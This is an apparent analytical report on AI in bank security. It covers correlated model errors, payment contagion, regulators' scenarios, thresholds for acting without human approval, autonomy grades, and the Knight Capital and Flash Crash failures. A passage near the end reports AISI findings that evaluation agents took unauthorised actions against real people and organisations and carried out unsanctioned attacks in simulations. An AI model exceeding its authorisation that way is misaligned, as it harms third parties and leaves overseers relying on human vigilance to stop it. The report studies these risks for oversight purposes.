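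Some of the evidence probably overstates the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar human feedback training and architectures as possible causes. However, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. When an unlikely event happens, careful forecasters all err in the same direction, even if they work independently.

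*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a more general objection. Any claim that models agree too much depends on a baseline for how often independent models would agree, and the paper finds that the estimated excess can "virtually disappear" under a different baseline. Kim and colleagues' baseline of one third assumes that the three wrong answers are equally tempting. If one is more tempting than the others, two independent models that both answer wrongly would choose the same answer more than a third of the time.

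The baseline makes no difference to a bank's losses, because a fraud that fools both of its models costs the same whether the models are similar or the fraud is hard to detect. But it does affect the remedy, since a less similar model would help in the first case, while the bank would need new information about the payment in the second.

None of these studies tested bank security tools. Many fraud models learn from payment records, which differ between banks, rather than from internet text, so these models' errors may overlap less. Errors may overlap more where several banks buy the same vendor's model. The findings apply most directly to language models that summarize alerts, search for flaws or write fixes.

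*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may overstate how independent a set of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave on the failures that matter. A bank can do this with frauds it has already confirmed. Suppose each of two models misses 100 frauds out of 1,000. If their errors were independent, about 10 frauds would get past both. If 60 do, the second model catches only 40 of the 100 that the first missed, and the bank should use that figure to judge how much protection the second model adds.

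### How a stopped bank drains money from others

An outage at one bank can also hurt banks whose own systems are working. Banks pay each other from reserves, the money they hold in accounts at the central bank, and they count on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones.

Suppose Bank B starts the day with £2 billion in reserves, expects £1.5 billion from Bank A and owes £1.5 billion to other banks. That morning, a security agent at Bank A wrongly isolates the server that sends its payments. Bank B pays what it owes, receives nothing from Bank A and ends the day with £0.5 billion. Bank A keeps receiving money that it can't pass on.

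In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated how far such a shortage would spread. They used records of payments between banks on Fedwire in 2018, which averaged about $2.8 trillion a day. They recalculated each day as if one of the five most active banks could receive payments but not send any, while every other bank carried on as usual. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day were more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. If Bank B's reserves average £2 billion and their standard deviation, which measures how much they normally vary, is £0.4 billion, the threshold is £1.2 billion, so a balance of £0.5 billion counts as impaired.

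On average, the loss of one of the top five banks impaired 6% of the other institutions, many of them very large. Together, the impaired institutions held 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's. The journal version of *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022) put the average at 31% of the network. The share of assets is much larger than the share of institutions because the five most active banks send close to half of all payments by value, and a shortage at one often passes to another.

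Another version of the analysis let the other banks protect themselves. A bank stopped paying for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceeded its incoming ones by more than they had at any moment in 2018. The impaired share rose by only about 1%, but the value of the payments that never took place could exceed 2.5 times the daily output of the US economy. Much of that was the attacked bank's own payments. The payments that other banks withheld out of caution averaged about 0.75 times daily output.

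To study a shared supplier, the authors used a list from regulators of the clients of a company that manages data and systems for large and medium-sized banks. They estimated that if all these clients stopped sending payments at once, banks holding an average of 60% of assets would become impaired. That figure appears to include the clients themselves, so it isn't directly comparable with the 38%.

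Failures at small banks can also impair large ones. On 23 of the 250 days, a well-chosen group of US banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could have impaired one of the top five if they had all stopped at once. Half of the smallest such groups had five members or fewer. Including the US branches of foreign banks raised the number of days to 180. Supervisors who concentrate on the largest banks could miss this risk.

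Although the study is about cyber-attacks, its calculation assumes only that a bank can receive payments but not send them, which a defensive mistake could also cause. The study mentions a similar case from March 2020, when Finastra, which supplies payment services to banks, disconnected its servers in response to an apparent ransomware attack, and some of its customers lost access to payments.

These numbers describe a severe day and are not a forecast. In the model, the attacked bank sends no payments for a whole day, whereas engineers might reconnect a wrongly isolated server within an hour and send the backlog. An impaired bank has an unusually low balance, but it may still be able to pay its debts or borrow from the central bank. If the outage lasted longer, however, the authors estimate that the total shortfall would grow from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the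 fifth.

Wrongly refused card payments probably do little harm to other banks by this route, because they are small compared with transfers between banks and mainly harm customers and shops. The danger to other banks comes from security decisions that can stop large payments, such as isolating a payment server or suspending the logins of the staff who run it.

### Scenarios from the Bank of England and the IMF

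In July 2026, the Bank of England used three scenarios to consider how often AI might bring a bank to a stop. The scenarios differ in how fast frontier models improve at attacking, how soon criminals obtain them, and how quickly banks and suppliers adapt. Even in the best case, where defenders stay ahead, banks still rely on a few AI providers.

In the middle scenario, AI still can't reliably attack well-defended targets by itself, and the largest firms adapt, but many smaller firms and suppliers do not keep up. Disruption then reaches several banks through a shared supplier or system. An attacker might break into a common supplier, many firms might struggle to patch and reconnect the same system, or a supplier might shut down its service as a precaution. A false alarm could trigger such a shutdown, so an oversensitive security system at one supplier could disconnect all its clients even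 if no attacker got in.

In the worst case, attacks improve rapidly and criminals obtain the models through leaks or open-weight releases. The Bank cites evidence that open-weight models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. Known but unrepaired flaws then pile up, attackers exploit the same flaw at several firms, and some firms rush out patches they haven't properly tested. Suppliers may be unable to help all their customers at once, which would slow recovery when the most banks need it.

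In the ten-bank example, the middle scenario mainly concerns β, the share of failures with a common cause, while the worst case also raises the total number of failures. The Bank attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, so they can't be used to calculate an expected loss. A bank can still use them to check whether its map of suppliers covers each route, including the precautionary shutdown.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors global financial stability, had emphasized the same shared dependence two months earlier. Its *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) argued that AI makes finding flaws cheaper and quicker, so attackers are more likely to find and exploit weaknesses in widely used systems at the same time. Reliance on a few software platforms, clouds or AI models increases the damage from each weakness.

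The IMF then describes how this damage could spread to the wider economy. Others may no longer want to lend to a bank with extreme losses from an attack. If several banks have to raise cash at once, they may sell assets in a hurry, which lowers prices and causes losses at other firms that hold the same assets. The IMF does not estimate how likely this chain of events is.

The IMF also named two things that limited the danger in May. The most capable models were not widely available, and specialised financial software, whose code is private, is harder to attack than open-source software. The IMF expected both protections to erode quickly. A month later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, though with safeguards against its use in such attacks.

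### A theory of shared AI agents

The scenarios describe how AI failures might coincide, but they don't show whether having more systems would reduce the risk. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) examine that question mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph dated August 2026. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the monograph gives only their own views.

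Nagaraj and Lee begin with many AI agents built on one model. The loss each agent causes has an individual part, which averages μ and is independent across agents, and a shared part, which equals M with probability p and is otherwise zero. As the number of agents grows, the individual parts average out but the shared part remains. They measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst fraction w of cases. If p is no larger than w, the expected shortfall per agent approaches μ + Mp/w.

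With invented values of £1 million for μ, £100 million for M and 0.5% for p, the average loss per agent is £1.5 million a month, rising to £51 million in the worst 1% of months. Adding another thousand agents would not reduce that worst-month average, though without the shared part it would approach £1 million as agents were added.

The derivation is sound, but most of the conclusion follows directly from assuming that one shock hits the agents together. The theorem doesn't show how likely such a shock is for any real model, or how many banks it would reach. It applies to a reliable shared model as well as a poor one, since halving p halves the shared term.

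Agents that share no model can still raise each other's losses by reacting to each other. If each agent's loss includes a fraction λ (lambda) of the others' average loss, the average loss rises by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). If λ never changes, the risk still averages out across many agents. But if agents follow each other more closely under stress, λ increases and their losses rise together. If the average loss without these reactions (μ) is £1 million, a λ of 0.2 in calm months raises it to £1.25 million, and a λ of 0.8 in bad months raises it to £5 million. In banking, this could happen if each bank's agent became more likely to disconnect a supplier after learning that other banks had done so.

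The evidence for this behaviour is mixed. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee had language models play a trading game originally played by finance professionals. The models relied on their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals, so they followed the crowd less. When the researchers instructed them to maximize profit, they began to follow the crowd in some cases where doing so was profitable. Nagaraj and Lee call their assumption that λ rises under stress a conjecture and acknowledge that no experiment has tested it.

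The monograph also models how a compromise spreads from one agent to another. An outbreak can become large if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Agents can compromise others through technical flaws or persuasive messages, and the two rates add up. If an agent compromises 0.8 others through flaws and 0.4 through messages, neither route could sustain a large outbreak alone, but the total of 1.2 could. Under the monograph's equation, such an outbreak would reach about 31% of the agents. But the equation assumes that agents connect at random, whereas payments between US banks run through a few very large banks, so neither the threshold nor the 31% should be applied to real banks.

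Nagaraj and Lee's strongest policy claim is that monitoring can't reduce the shared risk of irreversible harm, and that only measures taken beforehand can, such as limiting dependence on any single model. This claim, too, holds only if no review can stop the action before it takes effect. That is true of a Fedwire transfer, which is final once the agent has sent it, but not of a laptop that an analyst can reconnect or a large transfer that the bank holds for approval. Nagaraj and Lee state that all their numbers are illustrative and that fitting their model to real data remains the central open problem.

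### When a shared supplier is worth the risk

The best argument for concentration is that a company serving many small banks can afford specialists whom none of them could hire alone. Eisenbach and colleagues accept that such a company may therefore protect these banks better than they could protect themselves. Their results for small banks strengthen the argument, because large banks also benefit if a few weak ones are harder to disable. The IMF adds that AI can help remove flaws from widely used financial software before its release, which protects every user.

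These benefits depend on the supplier staying reliable as it grows, but growth may make it less reliable. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker's reward can rise with the number of clients while the cost of the attack stays the same. In the ten-bank example, suppose extra attacks raised the shared system's chance of failure from 0.5% to 1% a month. Each bank would then expect as many failures as with a separate system, but every failure would hit all ten banks at once. Clients may also watch a common supplier less carefully than their own systems, since each can rely on the others to do it.

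Banks have little reason to consider the wider risk when choosing a supplier. Each of the ten halves its own chance of failure by joining the shared supplier, and none bears the extra harm caused when all ten fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising a version of this problem in 2021, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each user but can leave everyone worse off than independent, less precise judgements would. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, also cite limited private incentives as a reason for governments to intervene, as the UK and EU have begun to do by designating critical suppliers.

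A small bank with weak defences usually has good reason to join a shared supplier, because it gains a lot of protection and adds little to the damage if the supplier fails. The case is weaker for a bank that sends a tenth of a country's large payments and can afford its own system. To judge which suppliers matter most, supervisors should therefore measure the value of the payments that would stop if each supplier failed, as well as the number of its clients.

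## Choosing which decisions AI may take without approval

A bank can limit the harm from a failing AI system by restricting what the system may do on its own. For many security decisions, the software can either act at once and leave staff to correct its mistakes, or propose an action and wait for approval. To decide how likely an attack must be before the software acts alone, the bank has to weigh the harm from acting on a false alarm against the harm from responding late to a real attack.

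### When acting at once beats waiting

Suppose a system detects a possible threat that is real with probability p. An analyst could correctly determine whether it is real, but that would take time. Let C be the cost of acting against something harmless, and L the loss the bank avoids by acting on a real threat without waiting for the analyst. On average, acting at once saves pL and costs (1 − p)C, so it is better than waiting when p is greater than C / (C + L).

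This is the same formula as for refusing a card payment, except that L now counts only the harm done during the wait. For the £400 camera, that is still the full £400, because the thief has the camera by the time an analyst has looked at the payment. If a wrongful refusal costs £10, the threshold is 10 / 410, or about 2.4%.

Suppose an AI agent suspects that an attacker controls the server that sends a bank's payments. Isolating a healthy server would cost £5 million in delayed payments and compensation, while waiting 15 minutes for an analyst would let a real attacker do £2 million of damage. The agent should isolate the server without approval only if the probability of an attack is above 5 / (5 + 2), or about 71%. At 60%, it should call the analyst and wait, even though an attack is more likely than not.

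These invented figures change with the circumstances, and the threshold changes with them:

| Situation | C | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst can decide in 15 minutes | £5m | £2m | 71% |
| At night, an engineer needs an hour | £5m | £8m | 38% |
| A standby server can take over payments | £0.5m | £2m | 20% |
| Ten banks isolate their servers together | £20m each | £2m each | 91% |

The standby server makes automation safer even if the AI doesn't improve, because a false alarm does less harm. A narrower action can have the same effect. If the agent could cut the server's connection to the internet but leave its link to the payment system, a false alarm might do very little harm.

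The last row shows why a threshold that suits one bank can be wrong for the banking system. The £5 million figure is based on the assumption that customers can turn to other banks. If ten banks isolate their servers on the same morning, each isolation does more harm. An alert at 80% would justify isolation by one bank alone, but not by all ten.

A real attack on all ten banks could also raise L, and if L and C both rose fourfold, the threshold would stay at 71%. But when the banks use the same product, a single faulty update can set off ten false alarms, so C is likely to rise more often than L. The ten alarms also count as only one piece of evidence because they come from one model. A bank should treat other banks' alarms as confirmation of its own only if they come from different products.

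No bank has much reason to raise its threshold for the sake of the others. The vendor is better placed to do so because it sets the defaults and can see when many clients' systems raise the same alarm within minutes of each other. It could then require approval for isolations that its product would normally carry out automatically.

### What the blocks look like over a day

Suppose a large bank checks 10 million payments a day, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of the frauds, or 1,800, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other payments, or about 10,000. If the bank blocks every flagged payment, it blocks about 11,800 a day, of which only about 15% are fraudulent.

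At the costs used for the camera, the bank still gains from blocking, which saves £720,000 in fraud and costs about £100,000 in wrongful refusals. Requiring an analyst to approve each block would also be impractical. Checking 11,800 payments at three minutes each would take 590 hours, a full day's work for more than 80 analysts, and the customers would have left the shop by then. The bank should still apply the threshold to each payment rather than to the average, since some flagged payments may have only a 1% chance of being fraudulent.

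Now suppose a faulty update raises the share of genuine payments the model flags to 2%. The bank blocks about 200,000 genuine payments in a day to stop the same 1,800 frauds, so fewer than 1% of its blocks are right. The wrong blocks cost it £2 million, and stopping the frauds saves £720,000. At these costs, the bank would lose less by blocking nothing once the model wrongly flags more than about 0.72% of genuine payments. The £2 million is probably too low, because 200,000 customers can't all reach the call centre on the same day.

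Comparing each score with the 2.4% threshold would not reveal the fault. The model still outputs high probabilities, but they no longer match how often the payments are fraudulent. The bank needs a check outside the model, such as an hourly cap on blocked payments.

### How fast attacks have become

Card fraud has long required automatic decisions, so the present dispute is mostly about cyber defence. Advocates of machine-speed defence argue that attackers with AI do more damage while an analyst decides how to respond. In the formula, their argument is that L is rising, so systems should act alone at lower probabilities.

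The best public evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which announced on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network kept its office, administration and research computers in separate domains and ran automated protection on its machines. AISI gave the models only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research computers. It gave them no login details and planted no route for them to find.

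Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

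Individual steps can be much quicker. The Bank of England cited an AISI challenge in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its source code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the challenge in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert took about 12 hours.

Progress has also accelerated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, AISI had estimated eight months. Two models released after February exceeded both trends. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so attackers may soon have similar tools, though AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match the latest jumps as quickly.

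In a joint statement in May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury advised firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that "operate at comparable speed to AI-driven attacks". The Bank's Financial Policy Committee strongly endorsed the statement in July. The statement adds no new expectations, but Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a clear signal of how the FCA will interpret its existing rules. A bank that decides not to automate a defence would therefore be wise to record why.

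The advice on repairing software is more urgent. Repairs that take weeks may have to take days, according to guidance from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), through which UK financial firms and authorities coordinate, as summarized in A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). In December, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, called for organisations to address flaws in connected systems within hours.

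### Whether approval is too slow

AISI's results show that firms need to respond quickly, but not that they must act without human approval. A ten-minute approval would take up about 3% of even the fastest Zero Energy run. An analyst would have had plenty of time to decide if the defenders had noticed the attack in its first hour, but the approval would have come too late if they had noticed it only in the last five minutes. Whether a firm can wait for approval therefore depends on the time between the alarm and the damage, which the test could not measure because no security team was watching.

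The test was also easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, some Windows protections were off, and an error in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying the results provide no evidence that "a model could evade a capable security operations team". Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so this lack of evidence should give little reassurance to a firm with weak defences.

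*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate set of simulated attacks published in June, found that AI attackers varied greatly from run to run, struggled with long chains of steps and left warning signs when they met defences. The first two weaknesses may not last, since the Astra models completed a long attack every time in the December results. Those results don't show whether AI attackers will keep leaving early warnings, but as long as they do, faster detection could give analysts the time they need.

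Evidence on automated containment also comes mainly from simulations. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI agents that attacked several simulated networks and succeeded 41% to 100% of the time. When the researchers added AI defenders, the attackers succeeded 0% to 55% of the time. In a scenario based on military intelligence, a defender running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 contained the attack within 48 minutes, and the attacker compromised none of the 15 computers. In a company network, the same defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised computers by 45%.

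Better monitoring mattered more than a larger model. alias2-mini, a small model that an organisation can run on its own computers, matched Opus 4.6 in the military scenario. In the company network, it detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, ten times faster than in the military scenario. A five-minute wait for approval after a 20-minute detection would make the response a quarter longer, but better monitoring could save hours.

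These experiments provide evidence about L, the damage that quick action prevents. They can't provide a realistic estimate of C, because a simulated network has no customers who lose their wages when a defender isolates the wrong server. For that, a bank would need records from its own operations, including every harmless program or user that the system flagged for blocking. If it relies on a vendor's figures for faster containment, it should ask how many legitimate systems the product isolated in the same period.

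Rik Ferguson of Forescout, which sells security software, said in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that defence at human speed would struggle against AI attackers. But he also warned that in critical environments a wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. He offered no measurements for either claim.

### When a person should approve first

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, advises defenders not to copy attackers' use of agents, even though this may leave automated defence struggling to keep up, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He points out that an attacker's agent can break a system and try again, while a defender has to keep the business running.

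Approval is most valuable before actions that the bank can't undo. An analyst can reconnect a wrongly isolated laptop, but if software wipes a server to remove malware, it may also destroy the only record of which payments the server had sent. If software wrongly blocks a payment for a house, the purchase may collapse before anyone releases the money. Here C can be many times larger than for an ordinary false alarm, and reviewing the decision afterwards does not reduce it.

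People can also have information that the model lacks. Suppose engineers move a bank's payments to a standby data centre late at night after a power failure. Large volumes of data leave the main servers at an unusual hour, under administrators' accounts, as they would if a thief were copying them. A model trained on past attacks might put the chance of an attack at 90%, but anyone who phoned the engineers would put it at almost zero.

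The reverse mistake is possible when an attacker behaves like an employee, for example by misusing a valid account. A score based on how unusual the activity looks is least reliable for this kind of attack. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: misuse of valid accounts, phishing, exploitation of public-facing applications, or exploitation of remote services. All four are familiar, so a bank can prevent some attacks with ordinary precautions, without having to choose between speed and approval.

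An attacker can turn an automatic defence against the bank. If the bank's software isolates any server that seems to be sending malicious traffic, an attacker who can fake that traffic can shut down payments without breaking into the payments server. The models in the Zero Energy test faked connections from inside the network, though to reach protected systems rather than to provoke an alarm. The formula gives the wrong answer here because isolating the server causes the loss, even though the threat is real. Raising the threshold won't help if the attacker can fake overwhelming evidence. A bank can require confirmation from a second source that the attacker is unlikely to control, such as the payment system's own records or an engineer.

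Another risk is that AI agents used for defence will exceed their authority. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counted such actions in 10 of 122 runs and found no evidence that they caused harm. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

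These tests can't provide a failure rate for a bank's defensive agents. In the July incident, AISI had given attacking agents internet access, disabled their developers' misuse filters and, in some runs, misled them into believing that the task couldn't be solved within its intended limits. But some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the activity only after it had begun, and in the most serious case a software maintainer stopped the agent by rejecting its code. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin of safety depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

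In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain that supervising an agent differs from supervising an ordinary program because the user sets the goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it and can change its plan as it learns more. An analyst who approves "contain the malware" has therefore not approved any particular action. They also warn that an agent's explanation of its reasoning can be plausible without being true. An approver should see the network records and the list of computers the agent wants to isolate, as well as its summary.

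Reed and colleagues note the risk that people will stop using independent judgement and accept what the AI suggests. An analyst who approves everything adds delay without preventing mistakes, so the formula overstates the benefit of waiting for approval.

### Four grades of autonomy

Most banks will need several levels of autonomy rather than one rule for all AI. The four grades below differ mainly in what happens if nobody responds:

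| Grade | If nobody responds | Where it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | The system changes nothing | Staff still have to work out what to do | Summarizing a malware alert and suggesting checks |
| Act after approval | The proposed action does not happen | Mistakes are very costly or permanent | Wiping a server |
| Act with a chance to veto | The action happens after a set delay | A short delay is affordable but a long one is not | Suspending an employee's account after five minutes |
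| Act and report | The action has already happened | Mistakes are cheap and staff can reverse them quickly | Refusing a card payment or isolating one laptop |

The scheme fits the official advice. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, proposes in its 2026 consultation *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that human oversight should match the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The NCSC suggests estimating how risky each defensive action is and automating the safest first, often those that only advise a person. It plans to build its own national system in similar stages. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the system would first find flaws and threats, then automate repairs, and eventually contain breaches, while each organisation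 kept control of its own systems.

Some firms already separate actions by risk. The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* reports what firms told the regulator and sets no new rules. It lists human approval for higher-risk actions and limits on models' permissions among the safeguards that make frontier AI useful.

The difference between approval and veto matters most when staff are slow to answer. In the earlier example of the payments server at night, an attacker does £2 million of damage every 15 minutes, and wrongly isolating the server costs £5 million. The on-call engineer in this example reaches the right decision within 15 minutes four times out of five, and otherwise takes an hour. Under the veto rule, the agent isolates the server after 15 minutes unless the engineer has stopped it.

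Compared with waiting for approval, the veto rule saves £6 million in the one real attack in five where the engineer is late, an average of £1.2 million per real attack. It costs £5 million in the one false alarm in five where nobody stops the agent, an average of £1 million per false alarm. The veto rule is therefore better than approval when the probability of an attack is above 1 / (1 + 1.2), or about 45%. Acting at once saves a further £2 million in every real attack, but the engineer can no longer stop four false alarms in five, which costs an average of £4 million per false alarm. Acting at once is therefore the best choice only when the probability is above 4 / (4 + 2), or about 67%.

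With these figures, the agent should ask for approval below 45%, start a 15-minute countdown between 45% and 67%, and act at once above 67%. A bank could require approval during the day, when analysts answer quickly, and use the veto rule at night. But it shouldn't use the veto rule for wiping the server, because an engineer who wakes up an hour later can't undo the wipe.

A bank can gather evidence for a higher grade by first running the system in advisory mode and recording what it would have done. Card payments provide thousands of cases in a single day. For the payments server, the bank has to show that more than 71% of the alarms that would trigger isolation are real. Reaching the usual 95% confidence level would require at least nine alarms, even if all of them were real, and collecting that many could take years. Simulated attacks can show that the agent recognises an intruder, but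 they provide little evidence of how often ordinary work will trigger a false alarm.

Another way to check some actions, Chismon suggests, is to prove beforehand that they can't do much harm. For instance, before software may close a network route automatically, AI could help engineers analyse traffic logs to establish that they know every route customers use. He thinks reliable proof of this kind still needs research. Until it exists, a bank that lets an agent act on important systems is relying partly on the agent's past record, which may no longer apply once the supplier changes the model.

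## Setting limits and stop controls: lessons from automated trading

An AI system allowed to act without approval needs limits that still work when its model is wrong. Banks can borrow some of these limits from financial markets, where software has long acted faster than people can check it. Two market failures, one at a single firm and one across a market, show how limits can contain an error or make it worse.

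### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital was a US broker that carried out about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

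The fault was in a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The program still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. Power Peg could now send orders without end, but nobody noticed because it was no longer in use.

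In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. As a result, the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

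At 8:01 am, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system began sending staff the first warnings, 97 emails that named the program and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, the eighth server began turning 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on.

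Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an internal account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions had come from. Technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and Power Peg started on those as well. The trading lasted about 45 minutes.

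### How soon a limit would have stopped it

Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that pace, a $10 million loss limit would have stopped the program in just under a minute, and a $2 million limit in about 12 seconds.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the internal account, but it applied to the size of the position rather than to losses, and Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others, for a total position of about $6.65 billion. The position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped the program in less than a second.

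A loss limit might have reacted more slowly than the average suggests. Knight's final loss came from holding and closing the unwanted positions, and some of it came after the trading had stopped. Knight's own buying also probably pushed prices up, so shares it had just bought could have shown a profit on paper. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Position size doesn't have this problem, because software can measure it as soon as a trade happens. Likewise, a bank knows at once how many accounts its AI has frozen, but it may not know for days how much the mistakes will cost.

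An even simpler control would have compared the orders leaving the program with the orders entering it, but the SEC found that Knight had no such check. A similar check at a bank would detect when a single malware alert led an agent to isolate hundreds of computers.

Knight had other limits, but they covered different problems. A cap on order prices didn't apply to the 212 orders, because they arrived before the market opened. Some strategies in one trading group shut down automatically when their losses exceeded a limit, but the order-splitting program had no such control. When Knight reviewed its controls in 2011, it mainly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if this program malfunctioned. Later that year, another desk traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether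 other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The SEC wrote the report with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

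That afternoon, a large investor set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor used an algorithm set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Such a rule normally slows selling when there are few buyers, because volume is then low.

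Volume was a poor guide on this occasion because high-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, bought from the algorithm and then sold rapidly to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded 27,000 contracts in 15 seconds. This raised the volume without bringing in investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. For example, if the traders passed 900 contracts among themselves ten times, they would add 9,000 to the volume, and the algorithm would sell 810 more contracts in the next minute.

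Passages from the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010) show that buying fell short of selling. In the 13 minutes to 2:45 pm, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. All investors reducing their positions together sold more than 80,000, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28 pm the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of falling prices. Some of the selling pressure eased and buyers began to return. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose. The investor's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW. It sold its last 40,000 contracts in about six minutes without causing another collapse, which suggests that the shortage of buyers mattered as much as the selling.

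Trading in individual shares broke down at about the same time, partly because of firms' own safety controls. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) summarizes the SEC's finding that most firms' programs halted automatically when the sudden price change breached their risk limits. Some high-frequency firms kept buying until they reached their own limits, then sold too. The limits protected individual firms but together removed buyers from the market when they were most needed.

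### Disagreement about the cause

The official report of September 2010 centred its explanation on the large sale, but many researchers and traders have disputed that explanation. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) describes the objections of Nanex, a market data company. Nanex blamed a combination of overloaded price feeds, delays in the New York exchange's quotation system, bad news from Greece and sales of E-Mini contracts. It also found that the investor's algorithm made most of its sales after prices had reached their lowest point.

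The official figures support Nanex on the timing, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when trading paused. But the algorithm had already sold 35,000 contracts, more than the entire 30,000-contract gap between sellers and buyers. The sale was therefore large enough to matter, although this doesn't prove that it caused the crash.

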